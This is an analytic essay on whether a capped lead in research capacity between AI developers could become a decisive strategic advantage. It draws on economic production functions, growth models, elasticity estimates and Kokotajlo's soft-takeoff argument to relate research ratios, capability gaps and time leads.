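# Whether a capped lead between AI developers can still be decisive

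## What a capped lead and a decisive advantage are

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many politicians now treat this contest as a race between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how this idea took hold in the United States in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They report that much of it rests on the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could dominate the world. People who hold this belief usually assume that a leader in AI can get very far ahead.

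Some economic models of AI research imply that one developer's lead over another cannot grow without limit. AI research requires computing power as well as ideas. If better AI cannot make up for missing computing power, the leader's research may never run more than a few times as fast as the follower's. A lead is capped if it stays below some limit however much the leader's AI improves. Whether a capped lead could still be decisive, meaning that it lets a developer or the state behind it overpower all its rivals, is a separate question.

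In a simple example, developer A has three times the effective research capacity of developer B, meaning that A's staff, AI systems and computers together do three times as much AI research in a month as B's. A and B may be private companies, but a large lead would matter to governments too. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the US government can buy strategic capabilities from independent AI companies, and that foreign governments may suspect close ties between company and state even where few exist.

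### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for a lead large enough to decide the outcome is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) still uses that definition. Money, factories, allies and weapons all count under it, so A's AI need not provide the whole advantage.

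Having such an advantage is different from using it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) separates whether a project will attain a decisive strategic advantage from whether it will then use that advantage to form a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-making body at the top of the world. Readers who discussed the summary took the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as a test case. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and chose not to. Another doubted that it could have, since the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity. A third noted that a government facing even odds of hegemony and destruction would probably decline the gamble. Patell and Guest base their whole paper on this distinction, asking how the United States could convince its rivals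 that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

Definitions also differ in how long the advantage must last. Patell and Guest define a state with a decisive strategic advantage as one that can get its way "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely, though they acknowledge that rivals might expect an American advantage to be temporary. Bostrom's definition sets no minimum duration, so an advantage lasting a few months would qualify if A could take control in that time.

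### Four outcomes that "winning" can mean

Winning a market is the easiest, because A needs only a product that customers prefer, and rivals can go on existing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch deck in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that the developers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Even if that came true, it would fall well short of Bostrom's definition. Grace observes that copies of one AI system could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different customers would be using them for different ends. The research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a more worrying case, in which feedback widens the lead until the follower cannot restore the balance.

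Winning a war is harder. A, or A's government, must defeat the other side's forces at a price it will accept.

Disarming a nuclear rival is harder still, because winning the war is not enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city. They therefore conclude that AI would confer what they call a decisive military advantage only if it increased military capability very rapidly and undermined the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described nuclear deterrence as a key check on even the most technologically powerful states. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* treats a disarming strike by the AI leader as a realistic possibility by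 the mid-2030s.

Permanent dominance is the hardest to achieve, because the winner must stop every rival from ever catching up. It could do this, for instance, by using threats or force to shut down all other AI programmes. Amadori and colleagues find that people who believe in AI-driven dominance include this among their expectations. They also note that the winning state might not remain internally stable.

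As long as rivals have nuclear weapons, Bostrom's "complete world domination" requires at least disarming them or making their nuclear threats useless in some equally reliable way. Patell and Guest's stricter definition also requires permanence. Showing that A could win a market or a war is not enough to show that A could meet either definition.

### Four ways to measure a lead

People who disagree about whether a developer is "far ahead" are often measuring different things. Suppose developer A has three times developer B's research capacity, and B would need six months to reach A's present level. Suppose also that B's training efficiency, meaning the quality of model it produces with a given amount of computing power, improves fourfold a year. It then doubles in six months, since two is the square root of four, so A is now twice as good on that measure.

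Suppose A and B (or their governments) have armed forces of equal size, and each side has put its AI into a tenth of its units. If A's AI makes those units twice as strong as B's, A's total strength is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, against 1.0 for B.

| Measure | What it compares | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of research capacity | People, AI labour and computing power at work on AI research | 3 to 1 |
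| Capability ratio | Quality of the technology on a stated measure | 2 to 1 |
| Time lead | How long B needs to reach A's present level | 6 months |
| Ratio of usable power | Weapons, output or control that each side can actually bring to bear | 1.1 to 1 |

So A is far ahead in research but almost level in the field. Under other assumptions, the gap in the field could be the larger one, because a single new weapon might turn a capability ratio of two into a much larger ratio of usable power.

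The qualification "on a stated measure" matters because the same gap can be large on one measure and small on another. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a made-up example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks and a $10 million model solves 40%. The gap is tenfold in money and twofold in tasks. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, his essay from early 2025, also contains a real comparison that resembles A and B. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two to three of what the major American companies had. He estimated that its V3 model was roughly a factor of two behind the American frontier on the scaling curve, which relates training effort to performance, and close to American models seven to ten months older. These are a competitor's estimates, and the chip count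 was unconfirmed.

Countries can show the same mismatch. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, but gained no durable lead in capability. The paper's main explanation is that developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power, which helps followers. The tenfold figure is an imperfect measure of research capacity, though, because much of a country's AI infrastructure serves customers.

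### Why a lead might have a ceiling

Suppose A's AI systems become good enough to replace its human researchers, and A can run as many copies as it likes. Every copy has ideas for better algorithms, but most ideas need to be tested by training or running a model on chips. If A's chips allow 300 such experiments a month and B's allow 100, A completes three experiments for each of B's once both developers have enough researchers to fill their machines. After that, extra researchers mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested, and smarter AI doesn't change the ratio. The ratio can be higher while B is still short of researchers, but A still can't run more than 300 experiments a month.

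This picture assumes that researchers can't get around the queue to run experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn from a small run what used to take a large one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output, but that ceiling disappears when the elasticity is above one and the inputs are substitutes.

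In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate that number for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the firms' mix of computing power and staff changed with the relative price of the two. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, reasoning that experiments grow more expensive as the best models grow larger. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean a hard ceiling. Neither figure is very reliable, because they had no direct data on research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024.

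*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed and identifies the same central question, whether the computing power that experiments need must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other inputs that could be the scarce one: human labour for the tasks that AI agents cannot do, computing power for running and training models, and data.

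### The sceptic's argument

Someone who accepts the ceiling can argue from it to the conclusion that A will never dominate:

1. However good A's AI becomes, A's research capacity stays below some fixed multiple of B's.
2. If the research ratio has a cap, so does the capability ratio.
3. If the capability ratio has a cap, so does the ratio of usable power.
4. A capped ratio of usable power is not enough to overpower all rivals.

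Therefore A cannot gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Premises 1 to 3 would establish that A's lead is capped, but not how high the cap is. Few people would expect B to survive if the cap allowed A a thousand times B's usable power. Premise 4 therefore needs to specify a ratio, which depends on the outcome in question. A ratio that wins a market may be useless against submarines with nuclear missiles. The premises also leave out timing. If A can act before B reaches A's present level, it matters little that B would have got there eventually.

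The word "all" helps the sceptic because the rivals' power is added together. If A faces five rivals, each as strong as B, and has three times the usable power of any one of them, it has three units against their combined five. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued that the rest of the world will still outpace a small group with better technology unless the group's technological edge outweighs its smaller size. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. One reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce the whole world, because controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the major armies, might be enough. The reader was in effect rejecting premise 4.

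### Who thinks a short lead could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the strongest version of the view. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI research rapidly accelerated itself, since AI might advance from roughly human level to far beyond it in those months. Amodei, more guarded, sees "at least the possibility" that a temporary American lead becomes durable if China cannot obtain millions of advanced chips, because AI systems can help build better ones.

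Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small gap would be decisive. They number successive levels of AI capability and suggest that dominating a rival at level 15 might require reaching level 30, and that no single step would be enough. They do not say how large a level is. If each level doubled capability, a fifteen-level lead would be a ratio of about 33,000, and a threefold lead would be less than two levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the gap grew. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

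In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue from the history of electricity that technologies with very many uses change military strength slowly and indirectly, which counts against a sudden victory for A. But they also argue that a country with a strong military and a strong civilian industry in the new technology can end the long transition further ahead than it began. They therefore reject the common view that such technologies soon even out differences in military strength.

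## How large a capability gap a capped research ratio produces

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. For AI research the main inputs are computing power (K) and cognitive labour (L), which covers human researchers and any AI systems doing the same work. If the two carry equal weight, research output is

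R = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The ceiling on A's research follows from this formula whenever σ is below one.

### Deriving the ceiling

When K = L = 1, R equals 1. If σ is below one, s is negative, so the labour term approaches zero as A's AI systems supply more and more cognitive labour. With A's computing power still at 1, output approaches (½)^(1/s), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

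| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |

These figures are illustrative, but the results depend heavily on the elasticity. At 1/2, a hundredfold increase in labour already brings A almost to its ceiling. At 5/6, even a millionfold increase would raise output only about 24 times, still well short of the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If computing power had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 1/2 would be 4. At an elasticity of exactly one there is no ceiling, but with equal weights, quadrupling labour alone still only doubles output.

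The ceiling on research output rises in proportion to computing power. Suppose A has three times as many chips as B, both have unlimited AI labour, and the elasticity is 1/2. A's output is then 6 and B's is 2, a ratio of 3. The ratio is also 3 at any other elasticity below one, because changing the elasticity multiplies both ceilings by the same factor. When computing power limits both rivals, the ratio of their research output approaches the ratio of their computing power.

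A's lead can temporarily be larger. If A has automated its research and B still has only its original staff, A's output is six times B's. At an elasticity of 5/6, it could in principle reach 96 times B's. Such a gap would last only until B had enough AI labour of its own.

### Estimating the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how laboratories responded to prices. If a firm minimizes its costs, this production function implies that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing raises computing power per employee by σ%. So they plotted computing power per employee against the ratio of wages to computing prices, on logarithmic scales, and took the slope as their estimate. They got headcounts from a business database and computing prices from chip rental rates. They took wages from company accounts where they could and filled the gaps with job advertisements and salary websites.

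Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the laboratories' computing power per employee rose more than proportionally. This gave the estimate of 2.58.

The specification that gave −0.10 measures near-frontier experiments by dividing a firm's research computing by the computing power used to train its models. Chips became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments rather than staff, as firms do when staff cannot replace experiments. The estimates therefore differ because of what they assume researchers need, which is either some amount of computation or experiments close to the size of the best current models.

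Neither version is clearly better. If raw computing power were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it fell to about zero. The version based on experiments, however, has worse data. With research computing fixed at a third of training computing, the number of frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

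They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but one check changes whether the raw-computing estimate implies a ceiling. With a different calculation of computing prices, that estimate fell to 0.89, which is below one and so implies a ceiling, which would be about 325 with equal weights. Another check, which used local wages to correct for hidden influences on prices, gave 0.13 for the experiments version and a ceiling of about 1.1. The same 27 observations are therefore compatible with almost no gain from AI labour, with a very large gain, and with no ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give their teams randomised amounts of labour and computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

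In the experiments version, A keeps a threefold lead in experiments only if it trains models at B's scale. If A instead uses its extra chips to train models three times as large as B's, each near-frontier experiment also needs three times as much compute. A then runs no more experiments than B, although its models still benefit from the larger training runs.

A could escape this limit if its AI learned to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a multiplier for this. A developer that can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. A multiplier that both developers share cancels out of their ratio, but one that only A's AI could raise would raise A's ceiling without raising B's.

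### From research capacity to technology level

Research capacity is a rate of work, while a capability ratio compares what the work has built up. The usual link between them is a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, its central equation is

progress = research^λ × level^(1−β)

Progress is how much the technology level rises in a month, and research is the research capacity in use that month. For AI, the technology level is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power.

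The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one and allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling research doubles progress, while at λ = 0.5 it increases progress by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β were zero, a constant research effort would raise the level by the same percentage every month. At β = 1, the same effort adds a fixed amount every month, so the percentage increase shrinks over time.

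The ratio r = λ/β combines the two effects. It is the number of times the technology level doubles when research inputs double, once the starting point no longer matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) solves the equation and finds that level^β grows with the running total of research^λ.

This gives the long-run gap between A and B. Suppose both start at the same level, their research inputs grow at the same rate, and A always has three times B's research capacity. Suppose too that there is no diffusion, so B learns nothing from A. Each month, A then adds 3^λ times as much to its running total as B adds to its own. Taking the β-th root to get from level^β to the level turns 3^λ into 3^(λ/β), so the ratio of A's level to B's tends to 3^r.

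The ratio rises toward that figure. If λ and β are both 1, the limit is 3, and the ratio is 2.3 when B has reached three times its starting level and 2.8 when B has reached ten times that level.

A permanent threefold lead in research can therefore produce a capability gap smaller or larger than threefold. Tadepalli collects published estimates of r with central values between 0.8 and 4. An estimate of 0.83 from computer chess gives a level ratio of 2.5. An estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, gives a ratio of 8, with a range of about 3 to 34. At r = 4, the ratio would be 81.

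The sceptic's second premise, that a capped research ratio implies a capped capability ratio, holds in this case, but the cap is much less reassuring than a cap of three sounds.

### When better AI adds researchers

So far, A's research capacity has not depended on how good its AI is. Now suppose that a developer's research capacity is its outside inputs (its chips and staff) multiplied by its technology level, because doubling the efficiency of its AI lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose also that A has three times B's outside inputs.

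A's threefold advantage first produces a level ratio of 3^r. That lead gives A 3^r times as many AI researchers for each unit of outside input, which multiplies the level ratio by a further 3^(r²). The next round multiplies it by 3^(r³), and so on. The exponents r + r² + r³ + … add up to r/(1−r) if r is below one, so the long-run ratio is 3^(r/(1−r)).

| r | Level ratio without feedback | Level ratio with full feedback |
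|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 81 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 19,683 |
| Above 1 | More than 3 | No limit |

When r exceeds one, each round of feedback is larger than the last, so the sum has no limit. This is also the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if a developer adds no chips or employees.

The sceptic can reasonably reply that these large ratios contradict the first premise. At r = 0.8, A's level is 81 times B's. Research capacity is outside inputs times level, so A's research capacity is 243 times B's. That can't happen if computing power limits research, because extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. The research ratio then returns to 3, and the level ratio tends to 3^r.

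Whitfill and Wu similarly find that with an elasticity below one, AI research can explode on fixed computing power only if ideas become easier to find as technology improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Between the extremes, feedback weakens quickly. With an elasticity of exactly one and equal weights, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research output by 41% instead of 100%. At r = 0.8, the long-run ratio then drops from 81 to about 4.3. A bottleneck that greatly weakens the feedback is therefore enough to rule out very large gaps, even without a hard ceiling on research.

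### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, contains a rough calculation of whether AI research has reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. It multiplies three numbers, and the threshold is a product of one:

- The return to research, which is r. The paper sets it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year.
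- The effect of efficiency on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Efficiency has to rise about 2.7 times to add 6.5 points.
- The effect of capability on research, meaning how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity.

Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, feedback would sustain itself if each additional index point made research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when measured speed-ups from AI were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

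Even the 9% is probably too high. According to the paper, the engineers' estimate is very likely an overestimate, and speeding up people's tasks raises total research output by less than the speedup, because labour is only one of the inputs. But the figure has probably also been rising, according to the same paper. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests AI had become far more useful to researchers. It also means research inputs were growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would reduce r.

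Feedback below the threshold still widens A's lead over B. If the 9% is taken at face value, each round of feedback is about 0.6 times the size of the previous one (9 divided by 15). With r = 1, the exponents 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … add up to 2.5, so A's long-run lead in efficiency would be 3^2.5, or about 16, without any self-sustaining acceleration. This illustrative calculation assumes that the feedback keeps its present strength and that computing power never limits progress.

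The feedback may also fade because AI helps with only some of the algorithms that a training run depends on. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI improves only one, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half. The feedback may also fade because AI improves much more at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimising code, than at other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this narrow acceleration as the more likely kind in the near term. A's lead could then be very large on tests of AI research and much smaller elsewhere.

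### Efficiency and the range of tasks

Jones's equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do certain tasks, the humans doing them become the bottleneck. A fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks if AI can do nearly everything but doesn't become more efficient. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above one on both measures, and the lower return determines the pace.

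Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07. The price of running AI at a fixed level of performance and three measures of training efficiency suggest that efficiency grew slightly faster than research staff. For capability, he uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that humans still have to do, and arrives at a return of 3.45.

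Both central estimates exceed one, but they are highly uncertain. When Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws. He warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and efficiency's growth rate accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

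For the lower of the two returns, 95% of the draws fell between 0.44 and 2.21. With full feedback, the formula gives A a long-run lead of 2.4 at a return of 0.44, and a lead that grows without limit at any return of one or more. The evidence therefore barely constrains the size of the gap if feedback is strong. But the closer the return is to one, the longer the two developers take to reach their final ratio, so the enormous long-run leads at returns just below one are a poor guide to the first few years.

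Tadepalli's model also favours A because it includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but omits the computing power their experiments need, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His result shows what could happen if experiments do not limit research, but it is not evidence that they don't.

### Shrinking returns to computing power

A large ratio of technology levels may still make little difference to what the models can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns to computing power diminish so strongly that cheap models will approach the best ones. They measure performance by loss, the average error a language model makes when it predicts the next piece of text. Their formula is

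loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the number of calculations in training and 1.7 is an error that no model can remove.

According to this formula, three times the computing power lowers the removable part of the loss by only 16%, and halving it takes an 81-fold advantage. If A keeps a threefold lead, the absolute gap also shrinks as both developers use more computing power. Their losses differ by about 0.032 when B trains with 10^24 calculations, and by about 0.011 when B uses 10^27.

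Gundlach and colleagues consider a much more unequal race. One developer raises its spending about 3.6-fold every year, while the other can never spend more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms. With their main parameter values, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then narrows, even though the ratio of computing power grows without limit. In Jones's equation the reverse can happen, with the performance gap growing while the ratio of inputs stays capped.

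Much of this convergence comes from the shared algorithms. The small developer's effective computing power grows almost fourfold a year on its fixed budget, and most of that growth comes from algorithms that someone has to discover and the small developer has to obtain. If A kept its discoveries to itself, B would fall behind in the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume everyone shares.

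The size of the gap also depends on how capability is measured. Scores on the Epoch index have risen by a roughly constant amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor. A threefold efficiency advantage therefore adds about 7 points regardless of model size, a little under half the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A 16-fold advantage adds about 18 points, slightly more than the full difference.

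Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right will finish a hundred-step task without error 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right will do so only 13% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find a milder version of this effect in their model, where the larger developer keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row.

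The researchers call their data inconclusive. Among models in a fixed price range, the gap to the best model had narrowed quickly by 2025, but among models of a fixed size, it seemed to be constant or growing.

They also list exceptions to their argument, which concerns models that imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts and can go beyond human examples. It also may not hold in adversarial settings, where each side looks for situations that the other handles badly and a slight edge can decide most contests, as a slightly faster runner wins most races. In those settings, returns might diminish again only as both sides approach perfect play. These exceptions are serious for a contest between A and B, because a struggle for strategic advantage is adversarial by definition.

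### A threefold lead in a race with a finish line

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures leads in time. It models laboratories competing to get from AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning, where capability is set at 0, to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, where it is set at 1. The pace of research depends on the square root of research computing, so four times as many chips only doubles it. With the same chips, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. The first laboratory to reach 1 has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but all of them share the risk of a catastrophe.

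In Gan's main scenario, three competing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A rule that sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, extends this to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the useful result is the comparison between outcomes with and without the rule. If the risk at full speed is instead 25%, the rule lowers it to about 4%.

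A lead only moderately raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Being one year ahead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, which gives it a 55% chance against two rivals who are level with each other. Gan set the multiplier at 2.5 so that competing laboratories would choose to put half of their computing power into research, and did not observe it in any market.

His equations also show the effect of a threefold lead in research computing when progress accelerates. In this example, A and B start together, and B has a third of A's research computing throughout. At first, A progresses only 1.7 times as fast as B (the square root of three). But A reaches the more productive stages earlier, and when it finishes after 18 months, B has covered only about 32% of the distance. B then covers the rest in less than seven months.

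## Whether faster progress makes a lead of months decisive

The value of a seven-month lead depends on how much AI improves in seven months. If capability doubles at a steady pace, this formula converts a ratio into time:

time lead = log₂(capability ratio) × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two developers' capabilities is the number of doublings that separate them. A developer three times as capable as its rival is therefore about 1.6 doublings ahead. METR's task lengths double roughly every four months, and at that rate the developer's lead is about 6.3 months. If capability doubled every month, the lead would be only about 1.6 months.

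A's threefold lead in research gives a capability ratio of 3^r, which may be above or below three. An eightfold ratio would be three doublings, or a year of progress at one doubling every four months. For simplicity, suppose A's lead in capability is also threefold.

| Capability doubles every | Time lead from a ratio of 3 | Ratio from a lead of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19 months | 1.4 |
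| 4 months | 6.3 months | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 3.2 months | 8 |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 64 |

If the ratio of A's capability to B's can't rise above three, faster progress only shortens A's time lead, which gives A less time to act before B reaches A's present level. If A can stay six months ahead while progress speeds up, the ratio soon becomes very large. People who think a lead of months could be decisive usually assume a fixed time lead, so they need a reason to expect it to last.

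### The argument from the industrial era

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, offered such a reason. He was answering people who expected AI to spread gradually among many projects, none of which could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. His reasoning had four steps:

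1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead 10 to 100 times shorter is enough, which means 3 years to 0.3 years.
3. Technology projects often have leads of about that length.
4. The leading AI project could keep its lead for several years by hoarding its discoveries.

To support the first step, Kokotajlo imagined sending all of 1939 Germany back to 1910. He guessed it would be about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He also pointed to naval warfare, where one ship of a new type could defeat a whole fleet of the old type, and to small, technologically advanced countries that conquered large empires.

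One objection to the thought experiment is that Germany in 1939 depended on imports that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. German tanks would have advanced quickly and then run out of fuel, because Germany had small reserves and the industry of 1910 produced too little fuel and steel to keep a mechanised army moving. A possible reply is that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its industry within a year or two. Neither side has worked through the quantities, but the objection shows that a technical lead depends on the economy that supports it. A could lose its suppliers to an embargo, for example.

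The second step assumes that the technological ratio needed for victory stays the same when progress speeds up. Suppose, as an illustration, that technology in the industrial era improved by 3% a year, which is closer to the growth of a whole economy than to the progress of its weapons. Thirty years would then multiply it by only 2.4, and A's threefold lead, worth 37 years, would be more than enough. But Germany's advantage in 1910 would have come largely from tanks and aircraft that had no real counterpart at the time, and a threefold lead on an AI test may not bring anything comparable.

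Kokotajlo also considered whether the other countries or companies could unite and withhold their discoveries from the leader. He thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, since AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage. That point supports his general conclusion but doesn't help A, which would then face a stronger rival.

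### The mistake about time

Kokotajlo later rejected his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In his original model, every project could use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets was ahead. Its lead in ideas grew even if everyone else together discovered far more. He says he mistakenly inferred from this that its lead in clock time would grow too.

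He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating on the ramp to a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between them grows from about 15 metres at 5 metres a second to about 90 metres at 30 metres a second. The comparison applies when every project keeps all its ideas secret.

In the more realistic case, he supposes that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which the follower can also use. Most of the acceleration then acts on both cars equally, like a strong wind behind them. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly because both cars are moving much faster.

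Suppose developer A discovers three ideas a month and developer B discovers one, and both keep them secret, while the rest of the world publishes 96 a month. After a year, A has 24 more ideas than B. But B gains 97 ideas a month, so it will reach A's year-end total in about a week. If the rest of the world published nothing, A would still be 24 ideas ahead after a year, but B would need two more years to reach A's year-end total.

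Kokotajlo therefore gave up the fourth step, that the leader could probably maintain its time lead. He now thinks that if the leader makes only a small share of all discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through a period of much faster progress is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage and that such leads are fairly common.

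Kokotajlo also kept an exception for concentrated research. He thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive advantage. Even against five rivals as strong as B, A would exceed that share, doing three-eighths of the research, or 37.5%. But he doesn't derive the 30% figure, so it is better read as his intuition than as a threshold.

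### Whether the lead in ideas matters more

A reader of the correction asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He had assumed that power depends on the time lead and that faster progress reduces the time needed. He thought it would be better to link power directly to ideas. Historical data could support this, he thought, if they showed that the years needed for dominance fell as new ideas per year rose. Nobody in the discussion had such data.

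In the made-up example, A has 1,188 new ideas after a year and B has 1,164. If strength depends on the total, A is 2% ahead and the secrets hardly matter. But one of A's 24 extra ideas might let it build a weapon that B cannot counter. Another reader distinguished a broad advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a tall one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. A cap on A's overall lead makes a broad advantage unlikely, but A could still have a tall one while B lacked the crucial idea.

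Time still matters for a tall advantage, because B may discover the idea independently or steal it before A can use its weapon. If A needs a year to build the weapon and B needs a month to find the idea, the secret is of little use to A.

### How followers catch up

Leaks and theft can narrow a lead without closing it at once. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bomb, but needed four more years to make its own. Copying an AI system could be much faster if a thief takes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because the thief can then run the model without repeating the training. Someone who learns only the method still needs the computing power and time to apply it.

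*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines how a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power might keep up. The developer could discover better methods itself, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. Only the first could put it ahead of the leader. Epoch AI doubts that developers with less computing power innovate faster, because finding better methods takes experiments, which need computing power, and the leaders can pay more for researchers.

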